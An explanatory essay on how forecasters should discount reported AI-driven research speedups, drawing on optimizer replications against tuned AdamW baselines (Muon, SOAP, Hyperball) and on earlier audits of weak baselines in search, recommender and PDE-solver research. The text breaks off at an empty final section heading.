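# How to discount reported AI-driven research speedups, using what replications against tuned baselines have found

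## What a research speedup claim measures and why forecasters use it

AI research and development is the scientific and engineering work that makes AI systems more capable. The companies that build the leading systems now use them for a growing part of this work, and some publish figures for how much faster it goes. Forecasters care about these figures because of an idea from 1964, when the computer scientist I. J. Good wrote that a machine smarter than people would set off an "intelligence explosion", since it could design better machines. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held on the question in July 2025. The participants broadly agreed that such an explosion was possible but disagreed widely about how likely it was. Outsiders had little basis for settling the question,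 because evidence on the automation of AI research was "almost fully dependent on patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) adds that most of the existing data come from capability benchmarks, which may not reflect what happens when people use the systems at work.

A forecaster usually starts from a number that someone else has reported. For example, a lab announces that AI has made its research four times faster, or a paper describes a training method that halves the cost of training a model. The forecaster often needs to correct the reported speedup before using it, and this correction is called the discount. There is no standard discount, and despite the name, the right correction is sometimes zero and sometimes upward.

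### The ratio and its baseline

A speedup is the cost or time needed to reach a result with the baseline, divided by the cost or time needed to reach the same result with the new method. The baseline is whatever the person making the claim compares the new result with: another method, the same work done without AI, or an earlier rate of progress.

In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gave people eight hours of active work to make a script for fine-tuning a model run faster. It randomly assigned each person one of two Claude models, the newer Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed roughly 4.4 hours to get as far as the Opus 4.6 group got in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast (8 / 4.4).

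The 1.8x speedup is relative to people who already had a capable assistant. If Opus 4.6 made people 1.5 times as fast as they would be without AI (a number invented for illustration), Fable 5 would make them about 2.7 times as fast as they would be without AI on this task. A forecaster who took 1.8 as the whole effect of AI would underestimate it.

More often, a bad baseline inflates the speedup. In terms of speed rather than cost, the ratio is the new method's speed divided by the baseline's, so understating the baseline's speed raises the ratio even though the new method is no better. A weak baseline is a comparison that makes the new result look better than it is. Weak baselines are easy to produce in machine learning because a training method's performance depends on its settings. Hyperparameter tuning is the search for good values of the settings that a researcher chooses before training,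 such as the learning rate, which controls how large a step the model takes at each update. If a researcher tunes the new method for weeks but copies the old method's settings from an earlier paper, the result reflects the difference in tuning effort as well as the difference between the methods.

Suppose the old method, with copied settings, takes 100 hours to train a model to a given quality, and the new method takes 50 hours on the same cluster. The reported speedup is 2. Somebody else then tunes the old method, and it reaches the same quality in 62.5 hours, a speedup of 1.6 from tuning alone. The new method's own contribution is therefore 2/1.6 = 1.25.

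How much of the claim survived? One could answer that the method promised to be 100% faster and was 25% faster, so a quarter survived. Or one could count hours: the method promised to save half the cost and saved a fifth of it, so 40% survived. Logarithms avoid the awkward choice, because speedups multiply and logarithms turn multiplication into addition. The retained share is the logarithm of the speedup found on replication divided by the logarithm of the speedup claimed:

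retained share = ln 1.25 / ln 2 = 0.223 / 0.693 ≈ 32%

Tuning accounts for the other 68%. A share of 100% means that the new method's full claimed speedup remained against the tuned baseline. Zero means that the new method only matched that baseline, and a negative share means that it did worse. The share can also exceed 100% if the original comparison understated the new method's advantage. Raising the claimed speedup to the power of the share converts the share back to a speedup. For example, 2 to the power 0.32 is 1.25 again, and a claim of 4 with the same share gives about 1.56.

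Researchers knew about this problem well before AI speeding up AI research became a concern. *The Neural Hype and Comparisons Against Weak Baselines* (Lin, 2018) examined a then-recent paper on document search whose new neural model scored 0.297 on a standard measure of ranking quality, against 0.287 for an older technique. Lin paired the older technique with a slightly better starting ranker, tuned the two together, and also got 0.297, though the neural model kept a small lead on a second measure. These are scores, not speedups, but the comparison has the same fault. Lin picked examples and made no claim about the literature as a whole. Lin's explanation was that careful tuning of the baseline only shrinks an author's own win, so even honest authors put less work into it.

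### Four claims and the baseline each one needs

"AI research is going faster" can mean at least four things, and people slide between them.

Some speedup claims are about training methods. Researchers proposing new optimizers, the procedures that adjust a model's internal weights during training, have claimed speedups of 1.4 to 2 times over AdamW, the usual choice. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, found no speedup above 1.4 times once they had tuned AdamW properly. In such comparisons, the "same result" is normally the same pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a base model predicts unseen text. The right baseline is the existing method, tuned as hard as the new one and run with the same model size and amount of data, ideally at the size somebody plans to train.

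A different claim is that an AI system found the improvement. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks for a faster version that still passes correctness checks. *The Research Loop*, which relays Anthropic's results, reports that Claude Opus 4 averaged about a 3-fold speedup in May 2025 and Claude Mythos Preview about 52-fold in April 2026. Both speedups are relative to the code Anthropic supplied, which nobody had fully optimized. A forecaster wants to compare the model's version with the same code after a competent engineer has worked on it with comparable time and tools. BeInCrypto's *Anthropic Admits AI Is Learning to Build Better AI Faster Than Expected* reports Anthropic's figure for skilled people as 4-fold. Against that baseline the model's margin is 52/4 = 13, a retained share of about 65% on a log scale. A 13-fold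 margin is still enormous, but it measures how fast one small program runs, which is quite different from how fast research progresses.

Claims about researcher productivity are often ambiguous. Anthropic published a productivity figure of 4x for its technical staff with Mythos Preview, but Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* points out that outsiders could not tell what the figure meant. It might mean that staff would need four times as long to do last week's tasks without AI, which overstates the benefit if some of those are tasks they would not have done by hand. It could also mean that the company would do equally well without AI if its staff did everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking as well as coding. This second meaning is close to the labour uplift that forecasters need, which is the factor by which AI raises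 what researchers get done in a given time with experiment compute held fixed. Redwood Research's own low-confidence guess for the labour uplift was about 1.55.

Labour uplift is measured against the same people doing the same job without AI, and that baseline is becoming harder to measure. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, had to redesign a METR experiment partly because more and more developers declined to take part if it meant working without AI. Code counts are easier to get. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) puts Claude's share of the code merged into the company's codebase above 80% as of May 2026. A share of code is not a speedup, because it includes no baseline time, so people who write a fifth of the code are not necessarily working five times faster. Anthropic also reports an eightfold rise in code merged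 per person per day, which does compare two periods. Kwa (2026) converted that rise into a labour uplift of about 2.8 by assuming that researchers had spent half their time coding and that a line of code is worth as much as before, but gave several reasons to doubt the second assumption.

Last, a lab's overall progress may have sped up. The main example is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimates that progress was roughly twice as fast as before. Progress here means how fast the lab's models improve on a capability scale, in this case AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. The baseline is the lab's own past, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's comparison period as March 2024 to October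 2025. To judge what AI contributed, the forecaster instead needs the pace the lab would have kept up over the same months without AI's help, with whatever extra computing power it would have bought anyway. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that allowing for the growth in Anthropic's research compute lowers AI's share of the acceleration from METR's estimate of 80% to less than half.

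### From a speedup to a takeoff forecast

These claims also come in different units, which a forecaster has to convert before comparing them. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains how the units are related. Researchers look for compute multipliers, the factors by which better training methods cut the computing power needed for a given capability. The method in the worked example would have a compute multiplier of 1.25 if its advantage held at full scale. Multiplying all such gains together, and then by the computing power used in training, gives "effective compute", which stands for overall capability.

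A compute multiplier is a one-time gain, however, and forecasting the pace of progress requires a rate. If a lab's methods normally become three times more efficient each year, a single 1.25-fold improvement is worth about two and a half months of ordinary progress (ln 1.25 / ln 3, or a fifth of a year). To make progress 1.25 times faster, AI would have to sustain a higher rate of such improvements year after year.

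The progress speedup is the factor by which AI raises the overall pace of AI progress, and it is usually smaller than the labour uplift. Researchers who work faster still have to wait for their experiments, which run on a limited stock of chips. Some progress also comes from training bigger models, which faster researchers don't speed up. By Redwood Research's rough formula, a labour uplift of 4 would make AI progress only about 1.75 times as fast. Other modellers use different constants and get different answers, but it is a mistake to enter a labour uplift of 4 into a model that takes a progress speedup as input. The phrase "four times faster" makes the two easy to confuse.

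Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from substantially helping AI research to far exceeding human ability. Forecasters define the endpoints differently. In *AI 2027*, a scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, takeoff runs from full automation of coding to superintelligence and happens within 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on the scenario's quantitative measures was about 65% as fast as predicted, which they later revised to about 75%. At 65%, and before any adjustment for other trends, the same takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

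Forecasters use a speedup estimate to set the starting point of such a forecast. They take the current progress speedup, add assumptions about how it grows as the systems improve and how much harder new ideas become to find, and run the model forward to each milestone. The starting figure matters even without any feedback: progress that would take four years at the old pace takes two years at a speedup of 2 and 3.2 years at 1.25. With feedback, an error matters more, because too high a figure both overstates how close today's systems are to automation and makes the next systems arrive too soon. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, show how much one estimate can change a forecast. They read METR's assessment as a progress speedup of 1.7 due to AI, and even their most aggressive model had given that level less than a 4% chance for that month. When they kept only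 the model runs that matched it, the median date for an AI that outdoes the best human researchers was February 2027. Three months earlier, the most bullish of them had given even odds of reaching that point before 2029.

A forecaster would need further argument to cut the 1.7 by whatever fraction tuned baselines have usually cut from optimizer papers. The replication evidence bears most directly on claims about training methods, where anyone with enough chips can tune the old method and rerun the comparison. Some of the same problems plausibly affect other speedup claims. Lin's point about motive applies at least as well to a lab choosing which of its own figures to publish as to an academic who wants a paper accepted. But the problem of undertuned baselines is harder to extend to those claims. Nobody can go back and tune Anthropic's 2024 rate of progress, and the known bias in productivity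 experiments can run the opposite way. Becker and colleagues think that developers' refusals to work without AI probably lowered their estimate of the speedup.

A discount borrowed from another case can be badly wrong, as Anthropic's code test shows. Applying the 32% retained share from the worked example reduces the test's 52-fold speedup to about 3.6-fold, which is less than the 4-fold speedup skilled people achieve on the same test.

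## Checking whether a training method's gain survives tuning and scale

Since 2025, several groups have retested claims that newer optimizers speed up language-model pretraining, using a tuned AdamW as the baseline. They got different results even though they tested many of the same methods, and the reasons for the differences matter to a forecaster as much as the results.

### What an optimizer does and how to measure its speedup

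During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text. At each step, the training program runs a batch of text through the model, measures the loss, and computes the gradient, which is how sensitive the loss is to a small change in each weight. The optimizer is the rule that turns the gradient into a change in the weights.

AdamW keeps two running averages for every weight w: m, the average of recent gradients, and v, the average of their squares. Its update is

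new w = w − η · m / (√v + ε) − η · λ · w

Here η is the learning rate and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Dividing by √v keeps the steps at a similar size even when some weights have much larger gradients than others. The last term is weight decay, which steadily pulls the weights toward zero. The researcher also has to choose its strength, λ, which is the subject of much of the dispute over newer optimizers.

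AdamW handles each weight separately, although most of a language model's weights belong to matrices. Muon, which Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, works on a whole matrix at once. It averages recent gradients into a matrix M with singular value decomposition UΣVᵀ, where Σ holds the strength of M in each of a set of directions. It then steps along approximately UVᵀ, which gives every direction equal strength so that a few strong ones don't dominate. SOAP, another matrix-based optimizer, rotates the gradient into coordinates where its rows and columns are nearly uncorrelated and applies an AdamW-like update there. Both do more arithmetic per step than AdamW.

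To measure a speedup, Wen and colleagues trained AdamW on several amounts of data D at each model size and fitted a curve to the final losses, L(D) = αD^(−B) + β. They used the curve to estimate how many tokens AdamW would have needed to match another optimizer's final loss, then divided that by the number of tokens the other optimizer used. If the other optimizer used 10 billion tokens to reach a loss for which AdamW would need 13 billion, its speedup is 1.3.

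A measured speedup is very sensitive to small differences in loss. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, point out that loss falls so slowly with compute (the exponent may be as low as 0.05) that a 2% difference in loss can correspond to a 40% difference in compute. A slightly mistuned baseline can therefore make a new method appear much faster than it is.

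### Ten rivals against a tuned AdamW

Wen and colleagues collected published claims of speedups, which ranged from 1.4 times for SOAP to 3 times for Dion, with most at 2. They then tested AdamW and ten rival training methods on models with 0.13, 0.3, 0.52 and 1.2 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues had found, using a model named Chinchilla, that a fixed compute budget produces the best model at about 20 training tokens per parameter. Wen and colleagues tested from 1 to 8 times that ratio, so their longest run at 1.2 billion parameters used 193 billion tokens. Developers often train well past the Chinchilla ratio because a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run afterwards.

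The team tuned the optimizers in three phases. In Phase I, they varied each optimizer's hyperparameters one at a time over a grid, kept any change that lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and repeated this until no change did. They did this for six combinations of model size and data. In Phase II, they covered six more combinations but tuned only the hyperparameters whose best value had shifted between settings in Phase I. Searching at 1.2 billion parameters for every optimizer would have taken too much compute, so in Phase III they fitted a formula to the twelve sets of results and used it to predict good values at that size.

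An undertuned AdamW baseline explained many of the claimed 2-fold speedups. Several papers, including those that introduced MARS and Cautious AdamW, took their baseline from the published GPT-3 recipe, which has a peak learning rate of 0.0006. Tuning only that learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million parameters. In Wen and colleagues' search, 0.008 worked best for one of their own small models, more than ten times the recipe's value.

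The comparison behind Sophia, another optimizer with a claimed 2-fold speedup, had a subtler fault. Its developers had tuned AdamW's learning rate properly, but their program did not fully shuffle the training data, which made AdamW's best learning rate much lower. With shuffled data, Sophia had no significant advantage on models below half a billion parameters. Readers of the Sophia paper would have struggled to notice the problem because the tuning looked fair.

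The matrix-based methods did best against the tuned baseline, but their speedup came near the 1.4-fold ceiling only at the smallest model size and fell to about 1.1-fold at 1.2 billion parameters. After the longest training run at that size, Muon had slightly lower loss than AdamW but no longer scored better on a set of standard benchmarks, averaging 66.98 to AdamW's 67.15. Extrapolating from 16 runs, Wen and colleagues predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters with Chinchilla-optimal data.

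A claimed speedup of 2 that falls to 1.4 against a tuned baseline retains ln 1.4 / ln 2, or 49%, of the claimed gain. If it falls further to 1.1 as the model grows, it retains 14%. The 14% is imprecise, because a speedup that rounds to 1.1 could be anywhere from 1.05 to 1.15, which gives shares from 7% to 20%. SOAP's developers were among the few who had tuned their baseline separately, and their claimed speedup of 1.4 retained about 78% of its gain at the model sizes where matrix-based methods gave 1.3. A forecaster who cut SOAP's claim by the same fraction as the 2-fold claims would have underestimated its speedup.

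The team also found that the loss curves of different optimizers cross. Researchers usually lower the learning rate toward the end of training. The loss then drops quickly, by an amount that depends on the optimizer, so a method that leads for most of a run can still finish behind.

### A replication that ranks the methods differently

At about the same time, Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025), in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, ran a similar test and got a different ranking. They trained 2,900 models, most with 124 to 720 million parameters, using about 30,000 GPU hours. At 720 million parameters, AdEMAMix and MARS beat every other optimizer tested by a noticeable margin, whereas Muon and SOAP beat MARS in Wen and colleagues' ranking. AdEMAMix and MARS are close relatives of AdamW that handle each weight separately. AdEMAMix adds a second, slower average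 of past gradients, and MARS adds a correction that reduces noise in the gradient.

One of the two explanations Wen and colleagues offer is batch size, the amount of text that goes into each update. The rival study did its most extensive tuning on its smallest models, with batches of roughly 20,000 or 100,000 tokens, while Wen and colleagues never used batches below 400,000. Smaller batches give noisier gradients, so methods that average out noise should benefit most from them.

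That fits AdEMAMix well enough but fits MARS badly. Semenov and colleagues found that MARS did poorly with their smallest batches and improved as the batches grew, ranking second at a batch size of 262,000 tokens.

The other explanation is more convincing. Both teams used large batches at 720 million parameters, but Semenov and colleagues used learning rates of 0.001 to 0.002, which they carried over from smaller models and did not retune for some optimizers. Wen and colleagues swept the learning rate at 520 million parameters and found the best values between 0.004 and 0.008. They also improved Muon's results by giving it separate learning rates for its matrices and for the embedding layers (which turn tokens into numbers).

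A replication can itself be badly tuned, and it may then understate the new method. Semenov and colleagues' results include an example. The original version of Muon, which had no weight decay, did worse than AdamW with small batches. A version that applied weight decay to all parameters did much better than the original at each of the three sizes where they compared the two. Someone who tested only the original would have reported a negative retained share for Muon and underestimated the method.

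Both teams were limited in how much they could tune. Semenov and colleagues chose most hyperparameters on runs of near-Chinchilla length and reused them for longer ones, although they retuned the smallest models for longer training. This was a sensible way to save compute, but part of any change in ranking with training length may come from hyperparameters that no longer suited the longer runs.

### Does Muon's gain fade with scale?

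The fall from 1.4 to 1.1 matters more to a forecaster than the ranking, because the leading labs train models far larger than 1.2 billion parameters. If the trend continued, Muon would give them no speedup.

There was reason to suspect the tuning here too. To test their formula for predicting large models' hyperparameters, Wen and colleagues ran a full search for AdamW, the baseline, at 1.2 billion parameters. The predicted hyperparameters came within 0.003 of the best loss, which is equivalent to about 2% of compute by Qiu and colleagues' conversion. But this test didn't cover Muon, for which the formula adjusted only the learning rate because one weight decay value had been good enough in all the smaller models.

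Qiu and colleagues then showed how much that could matter. They thoroughly tuned AdamW, Muon, SOAP and a related method, Shampoo, on a model with 190 million parameters. For larger models, they did not search again but changed the hyperparameters by rule, for AdamW as well as the other methods. They set the learning rate using μP, a theory of how it must change with a layer's width so that each update alters the layer's output by a similar amount. They made weight decay inversely proportional to width.

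With these rules, Muon, SOAP and Shampoo each kept a speedup of about 1.4 times up to 1.4 billion parameters. When the team left the hyperparameters unchanged as the models grew, the advantage shrank rapidly. When they instead scaled Muon's learning rate and weight decay by a rule that works well for AdamW, its speedup fell below 1.1 times at 1.4 billion parameters. The team also checked the larger models by doubling and halving the learning rate and weight decay for all four optimizers, and no change improved the result.

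This is good evidence that much of the decline came from under-tuning Muon, but it is not quite conclusive, because Qiu and colleagues trained only at the Chinchilla ratio and with small batches of about 120,000 tokens. They expect their 1.4 to be a lower bound, since matrix-based methods tend to gain more from large batches.

Some of the researchers behind the original finding have since reached a similar diagnosis. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026) trace the shrinking gains to constant weight decay. Modern language models contain normalization layers, which rescale the numbers passing through them, so doubling a whole weight matrix has little effect on the output. The output depends mostly on the matrix's direction. Weight decay then acts mainly by controlling the matrix's overall size, or norm, which affects how far each update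 turns the matrix.

The proposed remedy, Hyperball, fixes the norm of each matrix and the size of each update, so the learning rate alone sets how fast the matrix turns. It works with either AdamW or Muon. At 1.2 billion parameters, ordinary Muon again gave a speedup of about 10% over AdamW, while Muon with Hyperball gave 20 to 30%, and the gain grew as training increased from 1 to 8 times the Chinchilla ratio. Hyperball also made tuning easier. Across a wide range of model widths and depths, the best learning rate varied by a factor of about 1.4, compared with 2 to 4 for the ordinary versions.

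| Comparison | Largest model | Muon's weight decay | Speedup over AdamW | Retained share of a 2-fold claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | 1.2 billion | One value for all sizes | About 1.1 | 14% |
| Qiu and colleagues | 1.4 billion | Lower in wider models | About 1.4 | 49% |
| Wen, Dang and colleagues | 1.2 billion | None on the matrices; fixed norm (Hyperball) | 1.2 to 1.3 | 26–38% |

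Hyperball's gain may come partly from tuning. *HyperTransfer* (September 2026) studies when Hyperball is equivalent to the optimizer inside it. In a simplified network where only the direction of the weights matters, the researchers converted one method's learning-rate schedule into the other's and closely reproduced how the weights grew. If the same holds for full-size models, ordinary Muon could achieve Hyperball's gain with a better schedule. A forecaster can credit the gain to either method, as long as they count it only once.

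The evidence above 1.4 billion parameters is less controlled. Wen, Dang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 159 billion tokens, and Muon with Hyperball finished with a loss 0.04 lower than AdamW's, but they had picked both sets of hyperparameters by hand. In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026), Khona, Vavre and colleagues at the chipmaker NVIDIA trained models with up to 72 billion parameters, of which 8 billion are active for any one token, on 1 to 3 trillion tokens. Muon consistently reached a lower loss than AdamW, but the benchmark results were more mixed. On the largest model, Muon scored 4.5 points higher on coding and about 3 points lower on mathematics.

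Khona and colleagues did not tune each optimizer separately. They set Muon's learning rate so that its updates had the same average size as AdamW's, a shortcut that Qiu and colleagues consider incorrect for Muon. This may have hurt Muon's performance. AdamW's learning rate for larger batches came from a rule of thumb, so the comparison could be unfair to AdamW at those batch sizes. The result makes it hard to believe that Muon's advantage vanishes at 7 billion parameters, as the earlier extrapolation predicted, but it doesn't provide a figure for the speedup.

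Several labs have meanwhile adopted Muon for large models. Bai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi K2*, report training a trillion-parameter model on 15.5 trillion tokens with no sudden jumps in the loss, using MuonClip, a version of Muon with an added safeguard against instability. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) says DeepSeek uses Muon for most parts of its V4 models because it converges faster and is more stable. Motif 3, another large model, also relies mainly on Muon, according to *Motif 3* (2026), and *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026) reports that GLM-5 uses it too.

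A lab would be unlikely to take on extra engineering for a method that made its most expensive runs worse, but adoption is weak evidence of how large the gain is. Saving even a tenth of the tokens in a run of that size would justify the work, and a lab might switch for stability alone. The claim of a 2-fold gain still circulates. *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* repeats it from a 2025 paper by Liu and colleagues without mentioning the replications that found smaller gains.

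As of 2026, the evidence supports a decline in speedup with scale for ordinary Muon with constant weight decay, at least up to 1.2 billion parameters, but not a general rule about Muon or matrix-based optimizers. When both the optimizer and its baseline are well tuned, a reasonable estimate of the speedup is 1.2 to 1.4 times at around a billion parameters. None of these comparisons involved tuning the two separately at the sizes that leading labs train, so any figure for a frontier model is a guess and could be above or below that range.

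### Checks to run on a training-method paper

The first thing to check is the tuning budget. A careful paper lists the values it tried for each method, and the best value should lie inside the range, not at its edge. Giving both methods the same settings is a common substitute for tuning each one, but it can be badly misleading. In *Tune the Baseline First*, Xin (2026) tested a variant of Muon whose weight decay weakens as the learning rate falls. At shared settings, the variant had a speedup of 1.52 over Muon with constant decay. Those settings were too high for both methods but hurt the baseline more. After separate tuning, the speedup was 1.03, a retained share of 7%.

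Giving both methods the same small tuning budget can also bias a comparison. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues, 2026) compares AdamW and Muon using 23 candidate settings for each. A single setting picked at random was on average 13.7% worse than the best candidate for Muon and 7.5% worse for AdamW. With ten tries, both shortfalls were below 1%. A small budget therefore tends to hurt the method that is harder to tune, which in these experiments was Muon, the newer one. If a replication put little work into tuning the new method, its estimate of the gain should be adjusted upward.

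Methods should also be compared only after each has finished its own full run, including the final lowering of the learning rate, and not partway through a longer schedule. Small choices at the end of a run can change the loss by more than the gain under study. In Ousherovitch and Wang (2026), *Terminal Shrinkage Averaging Reveals a Schedule-Estimator Interaction in LLM Pretraining*, stopping the learning rate at 15% of its peak instead of 5% raised the final loss by about 0.0038 bits per byte. That is more than the 0.0026 gain Xin's variant kept after tuning, though the two results come from different models. When Ousherovitch and Wang averaged the final model with recent saved versions, stopping at 15% instead lowered the loss, so a fair comparison also has to apply such averaging to both methods or to neither.

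A result at one model size is weak evidence about the next. Three or more sizes are enough to see a trend if the researchers retuned at each size or used a scaling rule they had tested for both methods. Otherwise, an apparent trend may only reflect hyperparameters that suit some sizes worse than others. The trend can also be upward, as in Xin's experiments, where the share of the loss advantage that survived tuning rose from about 10% to 21% as the models grew eightfold. But those models were tiny, with at most 15 million active parameters, and the two larger sizes had only one run per setting, so the trend is too weak to extrapolate to frontier models. Training length and batch size need the same attention as model size, and ideally they should match those of the run the forecaster cares about.

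Finally, the speedup in tokens has to be converted into a speedup in time, by dividing it by the ratio of the new method's time per step to the baseline's. Wen and colleagues counted tokens because good engineering can keep the extra time per step under 10%, but a 10% overhead would cancel a 1.1-fold gain. *Factored One-sided Adam-Moment for Practical and Scalable SOAP* (2026) reports that, on a model with 760 million parameters, a Muon step took 15% longer than an AdamW step and a SOAP step took 2.3 times as long. With Muon's 15% overhead, a token speedup of 1.4 becomes a time speedup of 1.22, and a token speedup of 1.1 becomes a slight slowdown. The version of SOAP that the paper proposes took only 17% longer per step than AdamW and reached nearly the same loss as the original SOAP, so the overhead depends heavily on the implementation.

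Which optimizer is better can depend on whether they are compared by data or by training time. On language models of 18 and 34 million parameters, Akhtar and colleagues found that Muon was better for a given amount of data and AdamW was better for a given amount of time. Their unoptimized version of Muon spent more than half of the training time on the optimizer alone, which would not happen in a well-engineered large run. But the reversal can also occur in larger models. *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports that on models of the type used for image generation, with 1.3 to 15 billion parameters, Muon had the lower loss at a given step, while AdamW reached the same intermediate losses in less time.

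Counting tokens can also miss a benefit. Khona and colleagues trained their largest model with Muon at twice the batch size they used for AdamW, and still reached a lower loss. Doubling the batch size halves the number of steps for the same amount of text, so a lab with enough chips to process each batch in parallel could finish the run in little more than half the time, even if it used almost as many tokens.

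## Estimating how much claimed gains usually shrink

Often nobody has retested the method a forecaster is reading about, and the checks above give reasons for doubt but no number. One way to get a number is to look at similar claims that somebody did retest, which forecasters call a reference class. Researchers have rechecked published improvements against better baselines since at least 2009, in fields from web search to fluid dynamics, and nearly all of these audits found that the gains shrank. But the auditors chose their targets in different ways and measured different things, so their results are hard to average.

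### Audits from 2009 to 2023

Information retrieval, the study of search engines, has the longest record because its researchers share test collections. Each is a fixed set of documents and queries, with human judgements of which documents are relevant to each query. Many come from TREC, an annual evaluation in which research groups compete. *Improvements that don't add up* (Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues, 2009) used these collections to compare a decade of papers with one another. Most of those papers had reported only their own experiments.

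*Relative Significance is Insufficient*, a short companion paper by Armstrong, Zobel and colleagues, describes a survey of 108 papers. Many claimed significant improvements, yet scores on the main search task showed no upward trend between 1998 and 2008. On one collection, a free search system called Terrier beat all but four of the results published since its release in 2005. Scores on one web-search task did keep improving.

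The audit's own baseline was also a problem. Its graphs mixed results for short and long queries, and the best TREC score, which papers almost never beat, usually came from long queries. *Examining Additivity and Weak Baselines* (Kharazmi, Scholer and colleagues, 2016) compared the short-query results with the best short-query score. Several papers had beaten that score, and on two collections most had. Weak baselines were still common, but the claim that search had stopped improving was too strong.

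Lin's 2018 complaint about neural search models rested on two hand-picked papers. For *Critically Examining the "Neural Hype"* (2019), Yang, Lu, Lin and colleagues collected 109 papers with scores on the same test collection. In 36 of them (33%), the baseline was worse than the median entry in the original 2004 competition. The team also added five neural models to a well-tuned older method, and only one, DRMM, improved it significantly. DRMM's developers had reported a gain of 0.024 over a weak baseline, on a measure of ranking quality that runs from 0 to 1. Over the tuned baseline, it gained 0.012 to 0.014, about half as much.

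Lin publicly withdrew the complaint a year after making it, in *The neural hype, justified!* (2021), crediting the "exciting progress" made in the meantime. The paper cites several systems that rank documents with BERT, a language model that Google had pretrained on large amounts of text. The poor record of one generation of neural models had not predicted how well the next would perform.

Recommender systems, which predict what a user will like, have a similar history. Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019), in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, examined 18 neural methods from leading conferences and could reproduce only 7 with reasonable effort. Simple methods, such as recommending what similar users liked, often beat 6 of the 7. The seventh beat the simple methods but did not consistently beat a well-tuned linear model. Rendle, Zhang and Koren (2019), in *On the Difficulty of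 Evaluating Baselines*, carefully set up an old technique, matrix factorization, on a popular benchmark of film ratings and found that it beat the published results of all the newer methods.

*A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) retested ways of training a network to place similar images close together and found that years of reported progress had been marginal at best. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (Narang, Chung and colleagues, 2021) tested many proposed changes to the Transformer, the network design behind modern language models, in a single codebase. Most did not help meaningfully. Most of those that did were either minor or came from researchers who had worked in that codebase, so a gain can depend on the software around it.

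*No Train No Gain* (Kaddour, Key and colleagues, 2023) is the study closest to the subject of training efficiency. It tested six methods meant to speed up training, including the optimizers Lion and Sophia, at fixed compute budgets. The gains vanished against a baseline whose learning rate had fully decayed.

### Weak baselines across one literature

Most of those audits could show that a problem existed but not how common it was. In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2024), McGreivy and Hakim counted weak baselines in a systematic review of research on partial differential equations. These equations describe how quantities such as pressure and velocity vary over space and time. Standard methods solve them on a grid, and a finer grid gives a more accurate answer but takes longer. Many researchers have trained neural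 networks to approximate the answer faster.

McGreivy and Hakim looked for every paper up to April 2023 that used machine learning to solve a fluid-related equation and compared its speed with a standard method's. They left out physics-informed neural networks, a popular approach, because they were already known to be slower. Of the 82 papers they found, 76 claimed to beat the standard method.

A comparison counted as fair only if the methods had equal accuracy or equal running time, and if the standard method was an efficient one for the equation. The first condition is easy to break by accident. Researchers usually have a very accurate solver at hand, because they used it to generate the network's training data. The same solver could run orders of magnitude faster on a coarser grid, with less accuracy. If researchers time the accurate version against a less accurate network, they credit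 the network with speed that the solver could also have had.

Sixty of the 76 papers (79%) failed at least one condition for a fair baseline, 14 met every condition, and 2 were doubtful. When McGreivy and Hakim were unsure whether a paper met a condition, they counted it as met, so the true share of failures could be higher. Papers with fair baselines tended to report smaller gains, which suggests that very large claimed speedups should be discounted more.

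They then reran ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines, and in nine the new baseline was at least 100 times faster than the old one. The network kept some advantage in three cases, and the standard method performed better in the other seven. In two of the three, a claimed 1,000-fold speedup fell to 7-fold, a retained share of ln 7 / ln 1,000, or 28%. In the third, the network was reported to need 4 to 8 times fewer grid values but needed only 2 to 4 times fewer. Among the seven, one network with a claimed 24-fold speedup was 10 times slower than the standard method, a retained share of −72%.

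Seven of the ten reruns give enough information to compute or closely estimate a retained share of running time, and the median is about −33%. This median doesn't transfer to optimizers, because an efficient solver can beat a poor one by a factor of hundreds, while tuning AdamW gained at most about a factor of two. Applying the median to an optimizer with a claimed 2-fold speedup would give a prediction of 0.8 times AdamW's speed, but in tuned comparisons the best optimizers were 1.1 to 1.4 times as fast as AdamW.

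McGreivy and Hakim also estimated how many negative results go unreported. They sampled 60 papers on physics-informed networks, whose authors had good reason to know that their method was slower. Only 5 mentioned relative speed in the abstract, and 7 mentioned it anywhere. Of the 76 papers that claimed a speedup, 61 did so in the abstract. This suggests, but does not prove, selective reporting, and a forecaster reading this literature mostly sees the speedups.

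### Audits of reasoning claims in 2025 and 2026

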